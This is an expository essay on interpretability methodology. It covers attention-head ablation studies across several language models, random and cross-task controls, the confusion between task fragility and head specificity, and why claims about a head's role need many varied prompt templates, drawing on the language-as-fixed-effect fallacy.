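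Some tasks also lose accuracy more easily than others under ablation. Suppose that ablating the top five heads for task A lowers accuracy by 35 points on A and 10 on task B, while ablating five random heads lowers it by 30 points on A and 5 on B. The difference between tasks is 25 points in both cases, so it shows only that A is fragile, not that the top heads are specific to A. Researchers can avoid mistaking fragility for specificity by comparing several ablations on the same task, or by comparing the difference between tasks with the difference that random heads produce.

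### Consistency and specificity in five models

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares ablations on the same task. Its six tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and the easy and challenge sets of ARC, which contain school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit, $S$, contains the components that appear in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They repeated the whole procedure with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which uses a modified gradient.

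They measured consistency by the average share of a prompt's circuit $C_i$ that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

Median reuse was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP, so prompts from the same task mostly rely on the same components. If each prompt's circuit were a random 10% of the model, reuse would be about zero, because almost no component would appear in half of the circuits.

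The researchers then set the outputs of the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing dozens of components will harm a model whatever those components do, so the researchers also ablated a random set from outside the circuit, with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as the extra accuracy lost when ablating the real circuit instead of the random set, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. Necessity averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits and 0.11 for RelP circuits.

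A random control can show that a circuit matters more than an arbitrary set of components, but not that it matters to one task in particular. For that, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy lost on task A when the circuit for task B is ablated. The specificity gap for task A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B,$$

the damage from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average damage from ablating the other five. The gaps, in percentage points and averaged over tasks, were:

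| Model | EAP-IG circuits | RelP circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 5.4 |

With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit did almost exactly as much damage as ablating the task's own. The larger average for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models. Mean ablation gave similar averages, 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP, so the result does not depend on zero ablation.

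The choice of scoring method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

### MLP blocks and a few shared heads

These results are much weaker evidence about attention heads than they seem, because MLP blocks make up so much of the circuits. In Gemma 2 2B Instruct, each EAP-IG circuit contained roughly 21 to 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and at most one head. Any two such circuits must share most of their components, and a model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks will do badly on any task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit contained all 28 MLP blocks.

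This also weakens the random control, which is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, drawn from outside it. The addition circuit in Llama includes every MLP block, so none are left for the control. The specificity gap doesn't use the random control, but it can also mislead. If ablating any of the circuits reduces accuracy to almost nothing, ablating the task's own circuit can't reduce it much further, and the gap will be near zero even if the circuits contain some specialized heads. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit did become specific in most models.

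They also separated the components shared by two tasks from those used by only one, keeping only components that appeared for every prompt. Removing the components exclusive to one task usually harmed the other tasks about as much as that task, or more. Addition was the exception: removing its exclusive components cut its accuracy by 95%, and that of the other tasks by 25%.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. To see what the three shared heads do, the researchers recorded where each one attended from the last token, using 16 prompts per task:

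- Head 4.10 put 76% of its attention on the marker that opens every text, which suggests that it was mostly idle.
- Head 9.21 divided its attention between that marker and the body of the prompt. On the multiple-choice tasks, it attended to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads did.
- Head 15.18 put 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, more than almost any other head. On IOI, 47% went to the names, on logic 47% went to the truth values, and on addition 34% went to the digits.

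Head 15.18's behavior on the other tasks suggests that it attends more generally to whatever the question is about, although someone who studied it only on IOI might reasonably conclude that it handles names. The case study did not ablate the three heads separately, so this describes only the head's attention.

Circuits made of smaller units, individual MLP neurons, gave the opposite result. Their specificity gaps were 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 with RelP, but their median reuse was only about 4%. IOI was an exception to the high specificity, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

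A test with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from prompt to prompt. But each prompt's top 10% contains about 1,100 to 3,100 features, so part of the difference could come from removing many more features.

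### A test with heads only

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) zeroed each of GPT-2 small's attention heads in turn and left the MLP blocks unchanged. The main task was copying, in which the model continues a repeated sequence of four words, and the comparison task was adding two numbers. Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 copying prompts and tested them on 100 others. As controls, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads.

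Ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for heads from the same layers, and none of the 2,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

Ablating the same heads also lowered the log-probability of the right answer in arithmetic by about 0.27 nats, two thirds as much as in copying. The difference of 0.139 nats was larger than for most random sets, but not by enough to rule out chance ($p = 0.078$). In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$), although ablating the heads still clearly hurt copying more than either control did. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the heads chosen by the same procedure were specific to copying ($p = 0.001$), so the method can detect specificity.

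Four of GPT-2's five top-ranked heads are in the first two layers, where heads are likely to process input for many purposes. None of the IOI circuit's four induction heads is among the five, although they are named for this kind of task. This may be because other heads compensate when only one is ablated.

Huang's choice of log-probability matters because GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic problems right, so ablating heads could not lower its accuracy on them. If Huang had measured accuracy instead, any head that affected copying would have appeared to have no effect on arithmetic.

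The audit also found an easy coding mistake. Zeroing a head's share of the attention layer's final output does not remove that head, because the output matrix has already mixed all twelve heads together. Effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

### Choosing heads by attention pattern

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) first looked at what heads attend to, then tested whether those heads matter. The study covered four tasks: IOI, greater-than, continuing an ordered sequence such as the days of the week, and variable binding, in which a model reads where two people live and must then name one person's city. The models were Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only 8 of the 64 expert networks in a layer.

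For IOI, Xu looked for heads that attend from the last token to the indirect object, like name movers, and for heads that attend to the subject, like S-inhibition heads. For each of the other tasks, Xu looked for heads that attend to the token the task seems to depend on, such as the starting year in greater-than. Xu then mean-ablated the top five heads together and compared the effect with ten random draws of five heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage-point change in top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model's most probable next token is the right answer. Brackets show the mean and standard deviation for the random draws.

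| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, name-mover pattern | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| IOI, S-inhibition pattern | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Greater-than | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
| Ordered sequences | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |

Heads that attend to the indirect object clearly matter in OLMoE. In OLMo, the effect of ablating them is within one standard deviation of the random average, and Pythia did slightly better without them. Attending to the right name is therefore weak evidence that a head helps the model produce that name.

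The last row shows that an ablation can mislead without a control. The loss of 81 points is weaker evidence that OLMo's five heads handle sequences than it appears, because all five are in layer 0, and removing five random heads from that layer caused an average loss of 57.5 points. The control also needs more than one random draw. For OLMo's S-inhibition heads, Xu's original single draw raised accuracy by 5 points, which made the heads look infinitely more important than random ones. With ten draws, removing random heads lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, and the ratio of the S-inhibition heads' effect to the random effect fell to about 5.

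Xu also ablated each model's previous-token heads, chosen by a general test rather than separately for each task. This gives a direct view of one fixed set of heads across tasks, again as changes in top-1 accuracy:

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | −82 | +26 |
| Greater-than | 0 | −6 |
| Ordered sequences | −28 | −58 |
| Variable binding | −6 | −38 |

The same heads in Pythia are essential to IOI and irrelevant to greater-than. In OLMoE, they are important for sequences and variable binding but seem to interfere with IOI. Similarly, removing OLMo's previous-token heads raised IOI accuracy by 6 points and lowered variable-binding accuracy by 32. The ten-draw controls do not cover these ablations, so some of the smaller effects could reflect general damage.

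Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build many tasks on top of previous-token heads. The evidence for this comes from three tasks in one model, and OLMo, which is not a mixture of experts, showed nearly the same effect on variable binding. Xu's main finding is that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share a main class of heads with a comparable effect, but this similarity makes that finding less striking than it sounds.

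### Heads that make the answer worse

The clearest case of heads hindering a task was Pythia's variable binding. Ablating the five heads that attended most to the right city raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and ablating any one of them alone raised it by 13 to 23 points. These heads attended almost as much to the wrong city. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of a text, and Xu thinks their usual output was interfering with the task. Repeating the selection without heads of that type gave another set of five, and ablating those lowered accuracy by 16 points.

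The same exclusion failed in the other two models. In OLMo, three of the five original heads helped when tested individually, one hurt and one did nothing. The replacements had almost no effect as a group. Xu recommends ablating heads individually as well as in groups, since opposite effects can cancel out in a group's total.

Pythia's head 8.5 belongs to the group whose removal lowered the greater-than score by 69 points, and it is also one of the five heads that made variable binding worse. Xu did not report its separate effect on greater-than, so the other four heads in the group might account for that drop.

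### Top-1 accuracy and the logit difference

On IOI, OLMoE's top-1 accuracy was 58.6%, but the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject on 99.6% of prompts. When it was wrong, it therefore nearly always predicted a word other than the two names.

The model preferred the wrong name on only 0.4% of prompts, so correcting that preference can account for at most 0.4 points of the 26-point gain from removing previous-token heads. The rest must come from prompts on which the model had ranked some other word above both names. The heads may have made a name less likely to come next without interfering with the choice between names.

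Ablation results can also make heads look less important than they are. Ablating OLMoE's S-inhibition heads hardly changed top-1 accuracy but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads look unimportant in the table, but they do a lot to separate the two names, even though removing them doesn't change which name ranks higher on most prompts. Ablating OLMo's greater-than heads likewise lowered the logit difference by 1.98, while top-1 accuracy fell by less than a point. In Pythia, removing the name-mover heads alone slightly improved accuracy, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads turned the average logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47.

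### One sentence frame, and a conflicting GPT-2 result

Most of Xu's tasks use a single sentence frame. All 500 IOI prompts follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", in both name orders, and greater-than and variable binding also have one frame each. The differences between models hold for those sentences, but different heads might matter in the same model with another frame. The effects of wording and task are hard to separate because every change of task also changes the frame.

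Xu also reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 preferred the indirect object on only 57% of IOI prompts, and concludes that models of this size can't do the task. Wang and colleagues had found 99.3% for GPT-2 small. The prompt format is unlikely to explain the gap, because Xu's prompt template is the standard example of the task. More likely, the two figures describe different networks. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), lists its "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained with the nanoGPT code on FineWeb, a web-text dataset, not as OpenAI's release. The later paper, which reports the 57% figure, does not specify which weights it used, so this is an inference. Size and architecture can't explain the gap, since the five models of the same design that He and colleagues tested did the task almost perfectly. The comparisons among the three larger models do not depend on the GPT-2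 figure.

### Contrasting templates

Researchers can also look for general-purpose heads by comparing a task with a similar prompt that lacks the feature of interest. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) did this in GPT-2 small without ablation. The method works backward from a prediction and keeps the connections that contributed most to each sum in the residual stream. A head counts as active on a prompt if at least one of its connections passes a threshold.

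On IOI prompts, the active heads included most of the published circuit and several heads outside it that were active almost every time. Ferrando and Voita also ran the method on sentences with three different names, and subtracted how often each head was active on those sentences from how often it was active on IOI prompts. This removed the general-purpose heads, but also the previous-token heads, which belong to the published circuit and were active on both kinds of sentence.

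Which heads drop out of a comparison depends on the prompt used as the contrast. When Ferrando and Voita compared greater-than prompts, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with ones whose starting year ended in 01, the same heads were active in both. When the starting year ended in 00, the greater-than heads became less important. Their explanation is that the model still has to rule out "00" after a year ending in 01, whereas almost any ending fits after 00.

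They argue that this makes patching fragile, because its results depend on a template that a person has to choose. But measuring a head's activity is different from measuring the effect of patching it. A head could be equally active after 1732 and 1701 but pass on a different year each time, so patching its output from one prompt to the other would change the answer. The contrast with 01 tests whether a head carries information about the particular year, while the contrast with 00 comes closer to testing whether the model needs to compare years.

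A contrasting template also can't replace a test on another task. It removes heads that do the same thing with and without the feature of interest, such as a head that always attends to the first token. It would probably keep Llama's head 15.18 on both IOI and addition, because the head attends to the names in one and the digits in the other, and its output is likely to change with them. The head would look specialized in either test alone, and only comparing the two tasks would show that it isn't.

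## How broad the prompts must be for a claim about a head's role

A study needs more kinds of prompt to support a broader claim about a head. "Head 9.9 matters" can refer to one prompt, one template, the whole IOI task or the head's work in general, and researchers can easily move from a narrow version to a broad one without new evidence. A broad version also doesn't imply every narrow one, because a head can matter on average across a task but do nothing on a particular prompt.

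### Four claims of increasing scope

A researcher can test a claim about one prompt on that prompt alone, because there is no sampling error to reduce. The result can still depend on what replaces the head's output, as it did for the S-inhibition heads, so the researcher should try several replacements and compare the head with others in the same layer. If the effect is small, path patching can show whether other heads compensated.

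For a claim about one template, the researcher should fill the slots with many names, places and objects. For this kind of claim, 1,000 prompts are better than 50. The researcher should choose the head on one set of prompts and measure it on another, because a head chosen for its high score on one sample will usually score somewhat lower on the next. The researcher should also report a measure of spread, because the average alone will hide exceptions such as Lisa and Katie. ABBA and BABA versions of a sentence are best treated as two templates.

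A claim about a task needs many templates and a definition of the task written before the results are in. Otherwise, a researcher can decide afterward that any template on which the claim failed belonged to another task. The claim should also specify whether the head matters on average or on nearly every prompt. This made a large difference in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which built task circuits from components that recurred across prompts. With EAP-IG, components that appeared for at least 85% of prompts covered 61% of a prompt's own circuit on average, but those that appeared for every prompt covered only 38.5%. Components can also recur without being important. On the true-or-false logic task, prompts shared most of their components, but ablating the shared components did little more damage than ablating random ones.

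A claim about a head's general role, such as "head 9.9 copies names", has to be tested on other tasks and ordinary text, and on tasks the head should not affect. A name-copying head should matter when the answer is a name from the text and hardly matter for arithmetic, so if ablating it damaged both equally, that would count against the label. Besides ablating the head, the researcher has to check that it raises the logit of the name it attends to. Among the heads discussed so far, the copy-suppression heads 10.7 and 11.10 may have the best-supported general role, because they behave the same way with people, companies and countries.

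### Why more prompts can't replace more templates

Suppose a study uses $T$ templates with $N$ prompts each. The average over the prompts from one template equals that template's true effect plus an error with variance $s_w^2/N$, where $s_w$ is the standard deviation among prompts within a template. If the true effects of different templates have a standard deviation of $s_b$, the variance of the overall mean is about

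$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{I}) \approx \frac{s_b^2}{T} + \frac{s_w^2}{TN}.$$

Raising $N$ shrinks only the second term. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's average and the average over all templates of that kind.

In an invented example, both standard deviations are 1. The last column of the table shows the standard error a researcher would get by treating all the prompts as independent.

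| Templates | Prompts per template | True standard error | Standard error if prompts count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 67 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 15 | 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With one template, the researcher would report a standard error of 0.03, although another template could easily have changed the result by 1. The researcher couldn't detect this from the data, because estimating the spread between templates requires more than one template. Spreading about the same number of prompts over 15 templates cuts the true standard error to 0.26. Going from 67 to 10,000 prompts per template then barely changes the true standard error, but makes the study look twelve times as precise. The reported and true standard errors agree only when every prompt has its own wording.

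There seem to be no published estimates of these two standard deviations for the IOI heads. If templates hardly differed, with $s_b$ at 0.1, then 1,000 prompts from a single template would give a standard error of about 0.1, and extra templates would add little. A pilot study with a few prompts from each of many templates would show how much the templates differ.

Reusing the same pairs of names in every template also adds to the variance. With $P$ pairs, the added term is $s_p^2/P$, where $s_p$ is the standard deviation of the effect between pairs. Adding templates doesn't reduce this term. The "Mary Park" experiment reused its name pairs across templates.

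Even an accurate standard error describes only the uncertainty in the average effect. If the 15 templates in the example have a mean effect of 1.0, the average over all such templates probably lies between about 0.4 and 1.6. But if the effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the effect would be reversed on 16% of templates, where ablating the head would improve the model's answer. Finding no reversals in 15 templates would not rule this out. When none of $T$ randomly chosen templates shows a reversal, the 95% upper bound on the true share of reversals is $1 - 0.05^{1/T}$, which is 18% for 15 templates. Bringing this bound below 5% requires at least 59 templates.

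### The same mistake in psychology

In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Clark (1973) criticized psychology studies that had this problem. They tested people on a small sample of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. Their statistics allowed for differences between people but treated the words as fixed, so the results strictly applied only to those words.

*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) compares two titles for an imaginary brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. The usual analysis supports only the first title, though most researchers would prefer the second. Similarly, "Head 9.9 is a name mover" is a broader claim than a result from fifteen templates supports.

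Westfall and colleagues sampled 100 brain-imaging experiments at random and found that 63 should have allowed for variation between stimuli (the words or pictures shown). They knew of no ordinary study in the field that had properly done so. Most of the datasets they reanalyzed had test statistics inflated by 50% to 200%. In simulated experiments with moderate variation between stimuli, correcting for this variation shrank the effect, measured relative to its uncertainty, by 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants without adding stimuli made the overconfidence worse, as would generating more prompts from the same fifteen templates.

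In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with linguistic materials and found that two standard tests could, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least 10 times as often as intended. One test allows only for variation between people, and the other only for variation between items. Tests that allowed for both were too conservative when the items hardly differed.

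Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say Clark's critique profoundly affected how researchers analyze studies of language and memory. But according to *The generalizability crisis*, few psychologists treat stimuli, tasks or research sites as samples, even when they clearly intend to generalize beyond the ones they used.

### Templates are not a random sample

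The calculation assumes that templates are drawn at random, but there is no list of all possible IOI sentences to draw from, and the researchers wrote the fifteen standard templates themselves. Sentences written by the same people for the same purpose tend to be alike, and nearly all of these use a form of "give". Their spread therefore probably understates the variation among all the ways of describing a gift. The true uncertainty is likely to be larger than the formula suggests, so the lack of random sampling does not justify using fewer templates.

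The statisticians Cornfield and Tukey, whom Jessica (2024) quotes in the blog post *Two spans of the bridge of inference*, compare an inference to a bridge that crosses a river by way of an island. Statistics covers the span from the near bank to the island, and knowledge of the subject has to cover the rest. In their example, a geneticist experiments on one race of fruit fly. The statistics apply only to that race, but the geneticist will usually, and often wisely, extend the conclusion to the whole species or beyond. Cornfield and Tukey add that it can be worth accepting a weaker statistical span to move the island closer to the far bank.

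Using more varied templates to test attention heads will spread out the scores and may raise the standard error, but generalizing to untested sentences will then depend less on judgment. A researcher might argue that "handed" should work like "gave" because both verbs take a recipient. Such arguments can be unreliable, since replacing "and" with "alongside" removes much of a position signal.

Researchers can also define a population by the procedure that produces it. They could sample templates that a language model generates from a written specification, or sentences about giving from a large collection of web text. The statistical conclusion would then cover whatever that procedure produces.

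A reply to Jessica's post suggests asking which assumptions a generalization needs, instead of asking whether or not a result generalizes. It recommends poststratification, which estimates how an effect varies between types of case and then weights those estimates to match the population of interest. If a study published a head's effect for each template, other researchers could reweight the results for a different mix of prompts. They would still need a further assumption for any type of sentence the study left out.

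### What counts as one task

A claim about a task also depends on which prompts count as part of that task, and the main studies of prompt variation disagree about this. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are the most optimistic that one circuit can cover many prompts. They tested DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, in which the indirect object's name occurs two or three times. By their count, the standard IOI circuit has 26 heads and 110 edges. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 edges to the standard circuit and the TripleIO circuit adds 20, but neither adds any heads.

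The edge overlaps of 92% (110/120) and 85% (110/130) partly reflect the method, because the search started from the IOI circuit and restored connections to it. A separate path-patching test of every head provides better evidence. It found the same name movers and S-inhibition heads as before, and no strong new ones. Even so, the enlarged circuits reproduced only 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference.

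Heads with the same label also reacted differently to the DoubleIO prompts. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attended mainly to the second "John", while 8.6 split its attention. One induction head, 5.8, favored the repeated "Mary". There is therefore better evidence that the same heads matter on these variants than that each head keeps the same role.

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, an earlier version of the ACC++ study, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) propose analyzing families of prompts. They cluster the circuits of single prompts and use the most typical circuit in each cluster to represent a family. They argue that if every prompt had an unrelated circuit, explaining one prompt would reveal nothing about the next. Families avoid that problem in GPT-2 small, where the circuits group by name order. They are less useful in Gemma-2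 2B, where two circuits from the same template differ almost as much as two circuits from the whole dataset.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because different templates activate different circuits and the number of possible templates is unlimited. This conclusion assumes that new templates keep activating new circuits. But an unlimited number of templates could share a few circuits, and in subject-verb agreement, Wu and colleagues' clearest case, the templates fell into just two groups. A study could test the assumption by adding increasingly varied templates and counting the groups as it does so. If the count levels off, a fairly complete description may be possible.

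A weaker version of their conclusion doesn't depend on this premise. An intervention that works on tested templates may fail on an untested one. Wu and colleagues suggest using the similarity of the circuits for different templates as a rough measure of confidence that the intervention will work on the untested one too.

### Is a task defined by its circuit?

Researchers usually treat prompts as one task if a person could answer them all with the same procedure. Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit in the model. These definitions can group prompts differently. For example, discarding every repeated name works on ordinary IOI prompts but not on DoubleIO prompts, yet GPT-2 small uses the same heads for both.

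The new definition risks being circular. If a task consists of the prompts that share a circuit, then "one circuit handles the whole task" is true by definition. Any prompt found to use another circuit would belong to another task, so no replication could count against the claim.

The definition becomes testable if researchers form the groups with one measurement and check them with another. They could group templates by their circuits' edges, for example, and then see whether ablating a head has similar effects within each group. They could also predict from the wording alone which group a new template will join. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet, so researchers can use the definition to summarize results but not to decide in advance which prompts a claim covers.

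Deciding whether two circuits are the "same" is also difficult. Suppose they count as the same if their Jaccard index is at least one third. A circuit with edges 1 to 4 then matches one with edges 3 to 6, which matches one with edges 5 to 8, but the first and last share no edges. Something similar could happen with the greater-than prompts, whose circuits formed a continuum, so any boundary between tasks would depend on the cutoff.

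### Comparing heads, edges or signals

The three positions differ more than the evidence behind them does, partly because the studies compare different things. In an invented example, two prompts use the same four heads, and the bracketed numbers give the direction each signal travels.

| Description of the circuit | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 100% |
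| Edges | A→C, B→C, C→D | A→C, B→D, C→D | 50% |
| Edges with signals | A→C (3), B→C (1), C→D (5) | A→C (3), B→D (2), C→D (9) | 20% |

Two circuits with identical signals must have the same edges and heads, but circuits with the same heads can differ in their edges and signals. One researcher could therefore report that the circuit generalizes perfectly and another that the prompts use mostly different circuits, and both would be right. Nainani and colleagues' finding of the same heads on all their prompt variants is consistent with Franco and colleagues' finding of separate clusters for ABBA and BABA prompts in the same model.

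Franco and colleagues' own data support this explanation, since their clusters were sharpest when the comparison included the signals.

The choice of unit doesn't explain every difference between the studies. Nainani and colleagues changed how often a name occurs, while Franco and colleagues changed the name order and the surface wording. Wu and colleagues compared subject-verb templates that also differed in grammar. A claim about a head's importance requires ablating that head on each template, and a claim about how the head finds the right name also requires analyzing edges or signals.

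### A design for testing a head's role

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 9.9 in GPT-2 small helps the model name the recipient of an object. A reasonable study might look like this:

1. Define the range of the claim in advance, for example English sentences in which one of two named people passes an object to the other, cut off just before the recipient's name.
2. Write 40 templates with at least eight different verbs, and join the names with "and" in only half of them. Use 20 templates to choose heads and settle the method, and keep the other 20 for the final test.
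3. Combine each of the 20 test templates with both name orders and 25 pairs of names that did not appear in the first half. This gives 1,000 test prompts.
4. Make two variants of every test prompt, one with an extra mention of the recipient and one with a third person, for a total of 3,000 prompts.
5. Ablate the head with the same replacement rule throughout. Record both names' logits before and after, along with the head's direct effect.
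6. Repeat the ablation for the other 143 heads, which brings the total to 432,000 short runs, and compare 9.9 with random heads from its own layer and nearby ones.
7. Ablate the same heads on other tasks, including one that requires copying a name in a different setting and one without names, such as greater-than.

Researchers should hold out whole templates, because new prompts from familiar templates test only new names and objects. They should average the effect over the prompts within each template before calculating anything else. They can then report the effect for each template, the mean and standard deviation across templates, and the number of templates on which the effect changes sign. They should report results for ABBA and BABA separately instead of giving a standard error across name orders, because these are the only two orders possible here, not a sample from a larger set.

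Published studies already use most parts of this design, though none appears to combine them all:

| Part of the design | Published examples |
|---|---|
| Name order and wording crossed | Franco and colleagues, who traced signals instead of ablating heads |
| Results by template | Erramilli, for groups of heads |
| Task variants | Nainani and colleagues; Rai and colleagues |
| Separate prompts for choosing and testing | *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*; Huang |
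| Testing on a new subject | Li and colleagues |
| Check for changes of sign | Li and colleagues |
| Random controls | Huang; Xu; *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* |
| Other tasks as controls | Huang; *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* |

Wu and colleagues point out that robustness to paraphrase is not yet a standard test. The largest gap seems to be in ablation results for individual heads on held-out templates.

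The final claim should match the range of prompts tested. The reply to Jessica's post describes psychologists who generalized broadly from small experiments and then, when a replication failed, emphasized how narrow the original conditions had been. Researchers can avoid this by stating the conditions from the start. Suppose ablating head 9.9 lowered the logit difference on 19 of the 20 unseen templates in both name orders, but on only 11 of them when the recipient's name occurred twice. The researcher could then claim that head 9.9 helps GPT-2 small name the recipient in two-person sentences about giving, in either name order, but only inconsistently when the recipient's name is repeated. If the head also helped copy names on the other task and had little effect on greater-than, that would be some evidence for calling it a name mover in general, though two extra tasks are a small sample.
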